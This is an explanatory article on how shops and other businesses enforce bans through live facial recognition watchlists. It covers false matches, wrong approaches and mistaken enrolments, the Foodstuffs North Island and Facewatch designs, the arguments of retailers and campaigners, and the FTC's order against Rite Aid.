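# Human review and appeal when businesses ban people by automated identification

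## How a business bans a person by software

In an automated ban, a shop, casino, bar or arena excludes a person after software flags them as someone the business has barred. The business keeps a watchlist of face images of people it wants its staff to notice, with notes on what each person did. Cameras at the entrance photograph everyone who comes in. Live facial recognition software compares each face with the watchlist and sends staff an alert when it finds a close enough resemblance. The staff then decide whether to turn the visitor away. The business that runs the premises and enforces the ban is called the operator. The supplier, usually a separate company, provides the software and sometimes runs the watchlist too.

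Businesses barred customers long before this software existed, but guards had to recognise them from memory. This failed in Foodstuffs North Island's stores because guards change shift or leave and offenders change their appearance, according to the company's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The company franchises more than 300 New Zealand supermarkets, and its public page, *Facial Recognition*, lists 31 that use the technology. The British market is larger and works differently. Its best-known supplier, Facewatch, serves more than 100 retailers, including Sainsbury's, B&M and SPAR, according to Asian Trader's *Privacy campaigners criticise Facewatch's real-time police alerts*.

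### One ban, step by step

If a man shoves an employee at one of the New Zealand supermarkets, the store can use its CCTV footage to add him to the watchlist, a step called enrolment. Two authorised employees must first confirm that his conduct meets the store's criteria and that the picture is good enough to use. Foodstuffs North Island lists assault, abuse, property damage, theft of high-value items and breach of an earlier trespass notice as grounds. His entry holds his image, a description of what he did, his name if the store knows it, the number of any trespass notice and the names of the employees who verified the entry. The entry can stay on the list for up to two years. An accomplice, such as a getaway driver, stays for three months.

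The software converts the banned person's picture into a template, a string of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for photographs of two different people. When the person returns, the camera at the door captures their face, as it does every visitor's, and the software computes a new template and compares it with each template on the store's list. If none match, the system deletes the visitor's image and template within 60 seconds.

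Each comparison produces a match score, which measures how alike the two faces are. The operator sets a threshold, and only a score at or above it raises an alert. Foodstuffs North Island uses 93%, up from 90% in its trial, after the trial's evaluator and the Privacy Commissioner both advised an increase. With a higher threshold, the system flags fewer strangers but misses more of the people it is meant to find.

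A score of 93% measures how closely the visitor resembles the man on the list, on one supplier's scale, and not the chance that they are the same person. Only a count of real alerts can show how many of those above the threshold are right. The companies' wording obscures this difference. Foodstuffs North Island calls its figure an "accuracy level", and *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the privacy notice of the supplier Facewatch as it stood in April 2025, describes the number that staff see in an alert as a "percentage of certainty". An employee who takes that phrase literally will trust the alert more than the score warrants.

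The alert goes to trained staff. In the New Zealand stores, two of them must find the faces "reasonably identical" before anybody acts. If they do, an employee or a contracted guard approaches the man. The notes on his earlier behaviour help staff decide whether to speak to him or just watch him. They may tell him to leave and serve him with a trespass notice if he does not already have one. Staff then add an account of the visit to his entry.

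A customer who objects can ask the store what it holds about him, ask for a correction, or email a request for removal. At midnight on the day of the visit, the system deletes the image and template that triggered the alert. Head office keeps a record of the alert, without the picture, for three years. If the customer complains the next morning, any new comparison of the two faces will therefore have to use footage from the store's ordinary CCTV, which is a separate system.

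### Where the errors arise

A false match occurs at the comparison, when the software links a visitor to the entry of someone else who looks like him. The score is above the threshold, so staff get an alert for the wrong person. The visitor is not harmed if staff look at both faces and reject the match, but if they accept it, they turn away someone who has never been in trouble at the store. Foodstuffs North Island has a set procedure for such cases and offers the person a resolution led by tikanga, Māori customary practice.

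A wrong approach occurs when the software matches the right person but staff confront someone else. This can happen because the alert arrives after the person has walked in among the other shoppers, where an employee has to find him. Facewatch's alerts reach the retailer an average of nine seconds after a match, according to Asian Trader's *Live facial recognition triggered record 500,000 repeat offender alerts in 2025*.

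In the best-known case, staff at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, told Warren Rajah to leave in early 2026. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* reports that Facewatch later said he was not on its database and blamed human error. SmarterArticles' blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) adds that the alert concerned another person, and that an employee looked back and forth between her phone and Rajah's face before nodding to her colleagues. If this account is accurate, staff did check the match, but the check failed to catch the mistake.

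Outsiders cannot always tell whether staff approached the wrong person or the software matched the wrong face. Matt Arnold was scanning his shopping at a Sainsbury's in south-east London when two managers told him they would not serve him because of an incident. On his way out he saw his own face on a monitor with a red circle round it, according to Biometric Update's *Asda to deploy Auror crime intelligence platform across its stores*. Sainsbury's apologised the next day and blamed human error, not Facewatch. The circle might mean that the software had flagged him after all, or it might be an ordinary feature of the shop's CCTV display. The alert log, which the companies hold, would settle the question.

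A customer may be wrongly added to the list, perhaps weeks before anybody notices. The software and staff then correctly identify a customer who should never have been listed. On 29 April 2025 staff at a B&M in Cardiff told Byron Long, aged 66, that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. He had bought only a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit, and CCTV confirmed that he had paid for it, SmarterArticles reports. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused.

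Facewatch attributed Long's case to human error too. The phrase fits both his case and Rajah's, but it covers two different faults, and a business has to know which one occurred to prevent a repeat. Better algorithms, sharper photographs and a higher threshold reduce false matches, but they would not have helped either man. Rajah needed an employee to check correctly whether he was the person in the alert. Long needed somebody to watch the footage of the supposed theft before adding him to the list, and a quick way to get off it afterwards. A better algorithm makes a wrong entry more harmful, because it recognises the innocent person more reliably on every visit.

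### A list for one store or for many

A mistaken watchlist entry can affect a person at every business that shares the list. In the Foodstuffs North Island design, each supermarket has its own watchlist, and an entry in one has no effect in the others. Facewatch runs a common database. When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, closed an investigation of the company in March 2023, it called the "shared national facial recognition watchlist" a key element of the service, through which one business uploads a person and other businesses receive the alerts (ICO, 2023).

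Not every entry in Facewatch's national database is live everywhere. In 2022 the company's chief executive said that it shared an image with subscribers within 8 miles of the originating store in London and up to 46 miles in rural areas, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch counters Big Brother Watch’s biometric surveillance claims, plans expansion*. Circles with those radii cover about 200 and 6,600 square miles. He also stressed that Facewatch shares the images and that shops cannot. The company's own publications are less clear about how much a subscriber can see. Its sales page, *The UK’s leading facial recognition security system*, offers "full access to our complete database", but under the privacy notice a subscriber can browse only the incidents it uploaded itself and sees others' entries only when an alert arrives.

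| | Foodstuffs North Island | Facewatch |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the watchlist | Each store holds its own | Facewatch, for all its subscribers |
| Where an entry causes alerts | In the store that made it | At subscribers in the surrounding area |
| Who approves an enrolment | Two store employees | Facewatch, on a witness statement from the subscriber |
| What triggers an alert | A score of 93% or more | After a second algorithmic check, 99% similarity or a Facewatch analyst's judgement |
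| Who checks the alert in store | Two employees | The person who receives it |
| How long an entry lasts | Up to two years; three months for an accomplice | Up to 12 months from the last incident; two years where it involved weapons, bodily harm or a threat of either |

The two percentages come from different software, so comparing them does not show which system is stricter. The Facewatch notice is also inconsistent about whether a person checks every alert. According to one passage, an alert goes out if it reaches 99% similarity or an analyst approves it, which lets some alerts through without anyone at Facewatch seeing them. According to another, a trained employee checks every alert. The difference matters to a shop that relies on Facewatch to check alerts first.

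Sharing entries appeals to retailers because thieves do not confine themselves to one shop, but it also makes each mistake more harmful. If Long had been listed only at one B&M, he could have bought cat treats elsewhere, whereas a shared entry can also trigger alerts at the supermarket, the chemist and the corner shop. A longer list also includes more people the software could confuse with each visitor, and limiting alerts by distance keeps that number down.

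A shop that acts on a shared alert relies on another shop's account of the incident. Sainsbury's assured customers in *Everyone deserves to feel safe* (2025) that the system flags "only those with a record of criminal behaviour", but shop staff write that record. Facewatch lists people whom a subscriber reasonably suspects of an offence, on the evidence of a witness or CCTV. Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group, objects that the list has no criminal threshold and that the company receives no information from the police.

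Some systems fall between the two designs. Auror, a New Zealand company, sells a live facial recognition product in which each retailer builds a watchlist from its own crime records and cannot merge it with anyone else's, according to Biometric Update's *Auror expands UK facial recognition rollout for violent retail offenders*. Asda compiled its own list when it tried software from another supplier, FaiceTech, in five Greater Manchester stores.

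### Searching afterwards, and scanning documents

Retrospective facial recognition is used on footage of a recorded incident and does not scan ordinary visitors. Tesco announced in late November 2026 that it would extend Auror's crime-reporting platform to all of its roughly 3,000 British shops. Staff upload footage of a suspected crime, and trained employees at a central hub can then run facial recognition on it to find other incidents involving the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Tesco expands Auror crime intelligence platform to 3000 shops across UK*. The hub is in Daventry, Northamptonshire, and Tesco says the system does not record data on every customer, according to LBC's *Tesco expands crime reporting tech after ‘more aggressive’ attacks on workers*. Tesco's trial in some 200 stores identified 293 repeat offenders.

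Nobody receives an alert at the door in such a system, so staff are under no pressure to act within seconds, and the wrong approach as defined here does not occur. A false match can still attach one person's theft to another person's file, which becomes a wrong entry if the retailer later bans people based on those files. Retailers can also pool information without live scanning or facial recognition. Asda has adopted Auror's reporting software without facial recognition, and in Asda (2026) an Auror manager said that most of the prolific offenders found in the pilot were already known to offend at other retailers' stores in the network.

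Bars and nightclubs can enforce a ban with an ID scanner. Door staff scan a guest's driving licence or passport, and the software checks the name, date of birth and document number against a list of banned patrons. The list may belong to one venue or to a group. In Queensland, Australia, many late-trading venues have had to use networked scanners since 2017. The software compares text and numbers, so it doesn't need the similarity score or threshold that face recognition uses. False matches therefore have different causes, such as two guests sharing a name and birthday, or a guest using a borrowed licence. A person who was put on the list by mistake will be flagged, just as they would be with face recognition.

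The scanner also collects the identity details of every guest, banned or not. After reports that someone had offered identity documents for sale online, American legislators asked five identity-checking companies, including IDScan.net and Intellicheck, how they handle and retain such data, according to Biometric Update's *Identity checks reach further*.

### The owner's right to refuse entry

An owner of private premises may generally refuse a person entry, or ask them to leave, without giving a reason. In English law a shopper has the owner's implied permission to be there. The owner can withdraw that permission, and a shopper who then refuses to leave is a trespasser. New Zealand's Trespass Act 1980 allows an occupier to warn someone to stay away, and makes it an offence to return within two years. Two years is also the longest that Foodstuffs North Island keeps an offender on a watchlist.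 A few places restrict owners more. In *Uston v. Resorts International Hotel* (1982), a case about a card counter, the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that those who open their premises to the public may not exclude people unreasonably.

Three bodies of law limit a business's right to ban people. Discrimination law forbids it to turn people away because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability; in Great Britain the statute is the Equality Act 2010. Consumer law prohibits unfair or misleading treatment of customers, and can apply to a business that runs its system carelessly or misdescribes it. Data protection law governs how the business scans people and keeps its list of those banned. The ICO accepted that Facewatch and its subscribers had a legitimate interest in preventing crime, but told Facewatch that it had failed to balance that interest against people's rights and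 had breached several provisions, including those on lawfulness, fairness and transparency. Facewatch made or promised changes, and the ICO took no regulatory action.

A wrongly banned customer's legal complaint is mainly about the entry on the list, and only indirectly about being sent out of the shop. B&M could have turned Byron Long away for no reason, but once a business records him as a thief, data protection law requires the record to be accurate and gives him a right to have it corrected.

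## What retailers and campaigners each argue

Even if people have a right to get false records corrected, there is still the question of whether shops should scan their customers at all. Retailers and their suppliers defend scanning mainly as a way to protect staff, while Big Brother Watch wants the British government to ban it. The two sides disagree partly about values and partly about facts for which the published evidence is limited.

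### The retailers' case

Retailers' argument starts with violence in their stores. Sainsbury's *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026) cites a survey by the shop workers' union Usdaw in which 77% of shop workers had suffered verbal abuse and 53% had been threatened. The British Retail Consortium, the industry's trade body, has put incidents of violence and abuse at 2,000 a day across the country, and more recently at 1,600. In New Zealand, Foodstuffs North Island counted 7,257 "harmful events" in all its stores in 2025, up 5.9% from 2024. The category covers assaults, threats, robberies, burglaries and breaches of trespass notices. The hardware chain Bunnings recorded nearly 700 threatening events, including 32 physical assaults, in its New Zealand stores in the 2025 financial year, according to Biometric Update's *Bunnings introducing facial recognition to 42 New Zealand stores*.

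Facewatch told TechRadar that campaigners "are overlooking a shop worker's right to feel safe at work" (*Sainsbury's 'dangerous' facial recognition is back, months after ejecting an innocent shopper*). If an employee knows that someone with a record of violence has just walked in, she can call a colleague, keep her distance or think about how to calm him down. The shopworkers' union Usdaw has been more guarded about the technology. The Independent reports that its general secretary welcomed Sainsbury's efforts to protect staff but said the union looked forward to seeing the trial's results.

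The case for a watchlist, rather than more guards or better locks, depends on a few people doing much of the harm. Foodstuffs North Island attributes 47.1% of the incidents its stores recorded from 2023 to 2025 to repeat offenders, and 58% in the stores with facial recognition. Bunnings blames them for 34% of threatening incidents, up from 26% in 2022. A store can only count someone as a repeat offender if it recognises them, so stores without the software must be recording some repeat offenders as first-timers. The software was running in the Foodstuffs trial stores for almost two of the three years, so it probably raised the 58% figure. Foodstuffs' totals also include breaches of trespass notices, which only people already banned can commit. According to its *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, these made up 554 of the 4,933 incidents between July and September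 2024, or about 30% of those attributed to repeat offenders.

Foodstuffs North Island says its stores tried other measures before turning to software. They hired more guards, trained staff, changed shop layouts and installed fog cannons, which fill a room with thick mist to drive intruders out. Police told the stores that they do not attend thefts under NZ$1,000. The company rejects these measures because none lets staff spot a previous offender before he acts, as guards' memories are unreliable. Only a recognition system could meet that goal. If the goal is instead fewer assaults, extra guards are an alternative, and the company's trial did not test them against the software.

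Retailers also say that the software only prompts trained staff, who make the decision. This is a fair point when the alternative is a guard working from memory, who has no photograph to check and sometimes stops the wrong people without anyone logging it. But more prompts lead to more approaches. The evaluator of the Foodstuffs trial judged that the software most likely increased false approaches, because staff approached more people overall. Sagen quotes this finding from the Privacy Commissioner's inquiry report in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties. The number of people wrongly approached may rise even if a larger share of approaches are correct.

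### The evidence that crime falls

| Result | Stores and period | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 16% less serious harm | 25 Foodstuffs North Island stores, February to September 2024 | Change over time, against stores without the software; not randomised |
| 13% less serious harm, 23% less shoplifting, 31% fewer trespass breaches | Foodstuffs North Island stores with the software, February 2024 to July 2026 | Not stated |
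| 46% fewer incidents | Two Sainsbury's stores, from September 2025 | Not stated |
| Over 90% of identified offenders not returning | Sainsbury's stores with the software, as of July 2026 | None |

The Foodstuffs trial provides the best of this evidence. The company paid an analytics firm, Scarlatti, to evaluate it. Scarlatti estimated that the software had prevented about 100 serious incidents, or about four per store in half a year. Serious incidents include abuse and disorderly conduct as well as assault. Scarlatti attributed around half of the reduction to staff approaching people before they could do harm, and the rest to offenders staying away.

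Scarlatti meant to compare the 25 trial stores with others that lacked the software, but the comparison stores lost interest and their reporting deteriorated, according to Sagen's account of the inquiry report. The study ended up as a non-random comparison of how outcomes changed over time. Poor reporting could bias the result in either direction. If staff in the comparison stores stopped logging incidents, crime there would seem to fall, and the software would look less effective than it was. If staff in the trial stores also left incidents unlogged, the software would seem to have prevented them. The lack of randomisation is another problem, because a company that installs cameras where crime is at its worst will often see it fall afterwards anyway, as unusually bad periods tend to pass.

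O'Shea (2024), in *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, an article for the watchdog Consumer NZ, questioned the raw numbers. The company's early results claimed that 130 incidents of assault and abuse had been avoided in 25 stores over six months, but the company had reported the same number as the total for all 320 of its stores in the half-year to March 2024. It refused to give Consumer NZ the underlying data. The final estimate was lower but is also hard to reconcile with that total. If the 100 incidents avoided were 16% of what would have happened, the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 625. Part of the gap may arise because the final estimate covers a broader category of incidents, and part because trial stores recorded incidents they would previously have ignored. The percentage could still be right in either case, but the 100 avoided incidents would then include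 many that no store would previously have reported.

Foodstuffs North Island now estimates that the software averted 369 serious incidents between the start of the trial and July 2026. It attributes about 115 of these to the trial period, so the estimated rate fell from at least 16 a month during the trial to about 12 a month afterwards. Offenders may have got used to the cameras, or the evaluator may have changed the method. The company's assessment does not describe the method. The 31% fall in trespass breaches is stronger evidence than it looks, because staff who recognise more banned people should record more breaches. However, the fall would be weak evidence if staff had stopped recording a breach when they turned someone away at the door.

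The evidence from Sainsbury's is much weaker. The company announced an eight-week trial in Bath and in Sydenham, south London, and later reported a 46% fall in "theft, harm, aggression and antisocial behaviour". It gave no incident counts and described no comparison stores. The national trend cannot explain a fall that large, since shoplifting recorded by police in England and Wales fell by only 4% in the year to March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*. Chance could explain a good deal of it, because two shops may have so few incidents over a few weeks that the absence of one or two prolific thieves changes the total.

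Sainsbury's also said that 92% of offenders did not return, and later put the figure at over 90%. Nobody knows how many would have returned without the cameras. The software also counts only the returning offenders it recognises, so any it misses are recorded as having stayed away. Those who do avoid Sainsbury's may be stealing from competitors such as the Co-op instead. The company's next step was to add five London stores, partly to see what happens when several shops in one area adopt the system together. That could show whether offenders move between its branches, but not whether they move to competitors.

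### How fast the systems are spreading

Retailers have expanded their use of facial recognition without waiting for better studies. Sainsbury's used Facewatch's system in two stores in September 2025 and in more than 55 by early July 2026, and planned to add another 150 before Christmas, according to Biometric Update's *Sainsbury’s triples Facewatch facial recognition deployment across UK stores*. Facewatch sent 252,943 alerts in 2024 and 516,739 in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch FRT records twice as many UK retail alerts in 2025*. It sent another 297,433 in the first half of 2026, or about 1,640 a day.

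Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said that alerts had doubled because of growth in repeat and organised offending and pressure on retailers to act faster. More cameras and a longer watchlist would produce the same rise even if crime did not increase, so the count reflects the size of the network and is little evidence of a rise in crime. Fisher also estimates that Facewatch prevented £64 million of theft in a year. That is more than £100 per alert, and it depends on an assumption about what the people who triggered the alerts would have stolen.

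In New Zealand, Bunnings began introducing facial recognition in April 2026 with two stores in Hamilton, and Briscoes Group has tried it in 18 stores, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport*. iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027* reports that Bunnings plans to start using it in Australia in early 2027.

### The campaigners' case

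Campaigners object first to scanning everybody to find a few people. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the Foodstuffs trial scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,208 confirmed matches, or roughly one for every 187,000 scans. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told TechRadar that shoppers now face "airport-style security just to buy a pint of milk". Retailers reply that the system deletes unmatched faces almost at once. The Commissioner gave weight to deletion and other safeguards when he found the trial lawful, although he still rated the intrusion as high. In Britain, Sainsbury's says the system instantly deletes the image of anyone it does not recognise, but TechRadar reports that Facewatch keeps cropped pictures of faces for up to seven days in case a shop needs to review an incident.

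The second objection, which Big Brother Watch (2025) raised when Sainsbury's announced its trial, is that private lists punish people without a conviction or a hearing. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, says in *Innocent shoppers are being WRONGLY blacklisted by shops using facial recognition* (2026) that companies put people on secret lists without telling them or showing them any evidence. According to Big Brother Watch's *Shops’ use of live facial recognition*, people who suspect they are listed may have to send the company still more personal data, such as identity documents, to find out what they are accused of. Retailers can answer that owners have always been free to turn people away without a hearing, but before lists were shared, a guard's grudge could bar someone from only one shop.

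Food shops are also hard to avoid. TechRadar's reporter asked at the East Dulwich Sainsbury's how to opt out, and the only way was to shop elsewhere. That is easier in London than in a village with one supermarket. Sagen makes the same point about New Zealand, where two companies dominate the grocery trade and many towns offer no real choice. A ban from the only supermarket in town is more serious than a ban from a casino, because the person has to find another way to buy food.

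These objections explain why campaigners have little confidence in human review. An employee who compares two photographs cannot tell whether the person in them stole anything. The cameras still scan everyone else, and the person on the list still does not know they are on it. A review step might even help the practice survive, because the company can blame each mistake on an employee and leave the system unchanged. Sainsbury's and Facewatch have responded to the known cases in much this way.

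### The case for a ban

SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reports that campaigners, including Big Brother Watch, called the Sainsbury's rollout "shameful" and urged shoppers to boycott the chain. A petition asking the government to halt the use of facial recognition had passed 41,000 signatures by October 2026. Facewatch wants a different kind of legislation, and told TechRadar that it hopes for "a high bar of regulation" for private companies.

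Carlo says that the rest of Europe bans private companies from using live facial recognition and has fined supermarkets millions of euros. The claim about fines has a basis in Spain, where the country's largest supermarket chain, Mercadona, began using the technology in about 40 stores in 2020 to detect people whom courts had ordered to stay away. The Spanish data protection authority found this unlawful the following year, and Mercadona paid €2.52 million and abandoned the project. The claim of a Europe-wide ban goes too far, because European data protection law heavily restricts such systems but allows exceptions. In 2019 the Danish authority allowed the football club Brøndby to scan spectators for banned fans.

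A court had considered the case of each person on Mercadona's list, so the list addressed the complaint about the lack of hearings better than any British watchlist does. The regulator still objected because the cameras captured the biometric data of staff and every customer, including children. A fairer list would therefore not resolve the campaigners' first objection, which is to scanning everyone.

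Portland, Oregon, went further in September 2020, when its city council voted to ban private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels, starting in January 2021. The ban had a few exceptions, such as letting people unlock their own phones, and people could sue a business that broke it. With a ban like this, nobody has to judge how good a shop's checks are, but it also rules out a careful system that warns staff only about people who have attacked them.

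### From the shop's list to the police

Campaigners expect the systems to spread beyond their original purpose. In July 2026 Facewatch announced that it would alert the police within four seconds of the most serious offenders on its list entering a participating shop, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches*. Charlie Whelton of the civil liberties group Liberty objected that it is not illegal to enter a shop, even for someone previously caught shoplifting. Officers who respond to an alert may therefore find someone who has committed no offence that day. The Next Web's *UK shops are about to get a four-second line to the police* reports that Big Brother Watch accused the police of "inserting themselves into this cowboy operation".

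In October Facewatch began testing Facewatch Live, a free platform on which retailers record incidents, link several of them to one suspect and assemble case files for the police. It works with or without facial recognition, and Frasers Group, which owns Sports Direct, is among the first to try it, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch pilots free retail crime intelligence platform alongside facial recognition*. SmarterArticles reports that the platform can also pass data to Opal, a national police intelligence unit, but that Facewatch would not say which forces accept its files. Campaigners quoted in Woodhams (2026), *‘Cowboy policing’*, call the platform "ripe for wrongful privacy intrusion". In Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), Carlo calls the company's business "a pre-crime mass surveillance system".

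Sending a file to the police could also help with the campaigners' complaint about the lack of hearings. An officer might find that the footage shows no theft, and a prosecution would let the accused person answer the charge in court. But if the police do nothing, the person gets no hearing, and both the police and the shop hold the allegation. The benefit depends on whether the police examine the file and tell the retailer to delete an entry that the evidence does not support.

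Some operators limit the data they share. Foodstuffs North Island says it gives watchlist information to the police only when the law compels it to. Companies and governments choose whether to use facial recognition more widely, though one success makes the next easier to justify. Vladimirova makes this argument in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, about an Australian tribunal's decision that Bunnings did not need customers' consent. If safety justifies scanning shoppers without consent, she writes, the same reasoning could apply to workplaces and schools.

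### If review sometimes fails, can any review be enough?

The employee's check failed at the Elephant and Castle Sainsbury's in January 2026. It failed again in East Dulwich in August, according to Sainsbury's, which blamed human error. IBTimes UK notes that Sainsbury's was about to rely on the same check in 150 more shops. These failures are a good reason to fix the check before expanding, but they do not prove that no check could work. Two publicised cases also do not give a failure rate, because they include only people who complained and came to a journalist's attention.

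In the Foodstuffs trial, staff approached the wrong person nine times in about 870 approaches, and asked two of the nine to leave. The company says it then retrained staff and changed its procedure. Its 2026 assessment gives the number of incidents averted since the trial began, but not how many people staff have wrongly approached since it ended, so outsiders cannot tell whether the changes worked. Publishing that figure would help the retailers' case more than another estimate of crime prevented.

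These failures alone do not justify banning the technology. Campaigners could argue that even one wrongful ejection is too many, but that would also rule out guards acting from memory, since they make mistakes too. Big Brother Watch argues that scanning everyone is wrong even when the system makes no mistakes. This is the stronger argument for a ban because better review cannot answer it. It also does not depend on the stories of mistaken ejections, which people who reject the argument can treat as reasons for reform.

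### If crime falls, are the errors acceptable?

Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, said that the benefits outweighed the risk of approaching the wrong person. According to the trial's figures, staff wrongly approached about one person for every 11 serious incidents averted. Many people would accept that ratio if all the incidents were assaults, but fewer would if most were shouting matches, and Scarlatti's summary figure does not separate the two.

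Even a large benefit excuses only the errors a shop must make to get it. B&M would have caught just as many thieves if it had watched its own footage before listing Byron Long. Having an employee take a second look before approaching someone wouldn't reduce the number caught either. A retailer that cites falling crime therefore still has to show that its mistakes were hard to avoid, and the companies' own phrase, "human error", suggests that many were not.

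Staff and customers share the added safety, while a few people are wrongly accused. Barker cited a survey in which 79% of adults accepted facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%. That finding doesn't help weigh the trial's 16% reduction in harm against its errors, because those respondents would have accepted the technology for almost any benefit. Most of them could also expect never to be stopped by mistake. Misidentifications may affect some ethnic groups more than others. O'Shea reports that the woman in the trial's best-known misidentification was Māori. Foodstuffs North Island collected no data on the ethnicity of the other people misidentified.

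### The facts in dispute

Better evidence could settle several of these disagreements, whatever people think about privacy:

- Would extra guards reduce assaults as much as the software does? A trial would have to compare stores that had each.
- Do offenders who avoid a shop with cameras stop stealing, or do they go next door? A single retailer's figures cannot answer this.
- How many people do staff wrongly confront, with the software and without it? Shops would have to start logging the mistakes that guards make from memory.
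- How much of the benefit is less violence, and how much is less theft? Retailers argue mainly from violence, but theft made up about 60% of the 18,217 harmful and theft incidents that Foodstuffs North Island counted in 2025.
- How many people on the watchlists did what their entries allege? Someone independent would have to take a sample of entries and watch the footage.
- How many banned people can still buy food nearby? The answer depends on which shops in each area share a list, and it could change as more of them join.

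## What regulators require before a ban may be enforced

Regulators in several countries have taken a position between the retailers and the campaigners. They accept that a business may be able to use facial recognition to enforce bans, but only if its safeguards work in practice. They differ on which safeguards are needed. Much of what they have published is either guidance or an order against a single company, so a retailer can check alerts less carefully than regulators advise and still stay within the law.

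### How Rite Aid's system failed

The most detailed account of a failing system comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to keep out people it suspected of shoplifting and other crimes. In a federal court complaint, the FTC (2023) accused the company of an unfair practice because it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm from false matches. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. According to Alder, the editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, the company said that it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and had only piloted the technology in a limited number of stores.

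The FTC's reference to hundreds of stores is compatible with the complaint, which describes "over 130" stores as a majority of those using the technology in one period. That suggests a total of not much more than 250. The whole chain had 2,284 stores in 2023, according to Fox Business' *Rite Aid closes down all remaining stores after bankruptcy*.

Rite Aid's problems began with enrolment. It trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they enrolled at least tens of thousands of people. Staff took pictures from CCTV, with their own phones and sometimes by photographing a video monitor or a driving licence, and the company generally kept them indefinitely. Its written standards called for even lighting, both ears visible and no glasses, but staff regularly ignored these standards. One employee told the supplier that most of the captured images were inadequate,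 partly because many of the incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst.

A blurred picture loses the details that distinguish one face from another, so the software can match it to many people. In five days, a single Rite Aid entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country, and staff in several of those stores told customers to leave because of them. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99% of them from stores in or near Los Angeles. These made up nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in that period. Employees recorded what happened for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and they recorded a "Bad Match" every time, but the entry stayed active.

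Rite Aid could have caught many of these errors without comparing any faces. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts at stores over 100 miles from the one that had made the entry. More than 2,000 alerts would have required one person to travel between distant cities impossibly or implausibly fast, and a check of times and places would have flagged them. A limit on distance, like the one Facewatch applies to its shared entries, would have prevented most of the alerts for the Bronx picture.

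Employees who received alerts had little to help them reject a false match. They saw the two pictures but generally no match score. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to call out the person's name first, but by July 2020 most entries had no full name. Employees recorded thousands of cases of telling someone to leave because of an entry with no name at all. Rite Aid's policy provided for one or two hours of training, mostly on using the app. The company rarely checked that employees had taken it and never taught them how to compare faces.

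In one case the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the mistake. Anyone who had looked at both pictures before acting should have rejected the match. Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three FTC commissioners who voted for the case, partly attributes people's trust in such systems to automation bias, the tendency to believe what a machine reports (*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*, 2023). But some employees did more than the alerts called for. When the instruction was only to observe the customer or offer help, they more often recorded asking the person to leave than observing them.

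Rite Aid employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl over a false match, and her mother missed work because the child was so upset. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts with low match scores, which were more likely to be wrong, were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid never measured whether its errors differed by race or sex.

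Rite Aid never measured its system's errors. The first supplier's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid asked neither supplier for test results. It did not count false matches in its pilot. Its later software let staff record whether an alert was correct, but they recorded no result for about two thirds of alerts, so the company could not calculate precision, the share of alerts that identified the right person. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the system named one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

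### The Rite Aid order, clause by clause

The FTC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, lists duties that address these failures. A federal judge approved the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the FTC issued the order on 5 March.

Provision I bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in any shop, pharmacy or online store for five years. Provision II gave the company 45 days to delete its pictures and videos, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. Rite Aid also had 60 days to find the outside companies that had received this material and tell them to delete it. This duty did not cover government bodies, so an allegation that Rite Aid had passed to the police could remain in police files.

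Provision III sets conditions for any biometric security system the company might use, including facial recognition once the ban had run out. Rite Aid would have to:

- test the system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, in conditions like those in its stores and with people who had agreed to take part
- measure how often alerts were wrong, using evidence such as identity documents, and whether the rate differed by race, sex, age or disability
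- have a reasonable basis for each enrolment and written standards for the pictures
- review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong alerts
- record for every alert whether it was wrong and what staff did about it
- train staff at least once a year, including in how to judge an alert and in automation bias
- stop using the system if it had no sound scientific evidence that alerts were likely to be accurate, or if it could not promptly remove a risk of substantial harm.

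The monthly review would have removed the Bronx picture even with Rite Aid's poor records, because staff had marked more than two of its alerts as bad. The testing clause requires tests to reflect the part that employees play, so a laboratory score for the software alone would not be enough. The order does not specify how many employees must check an alert.

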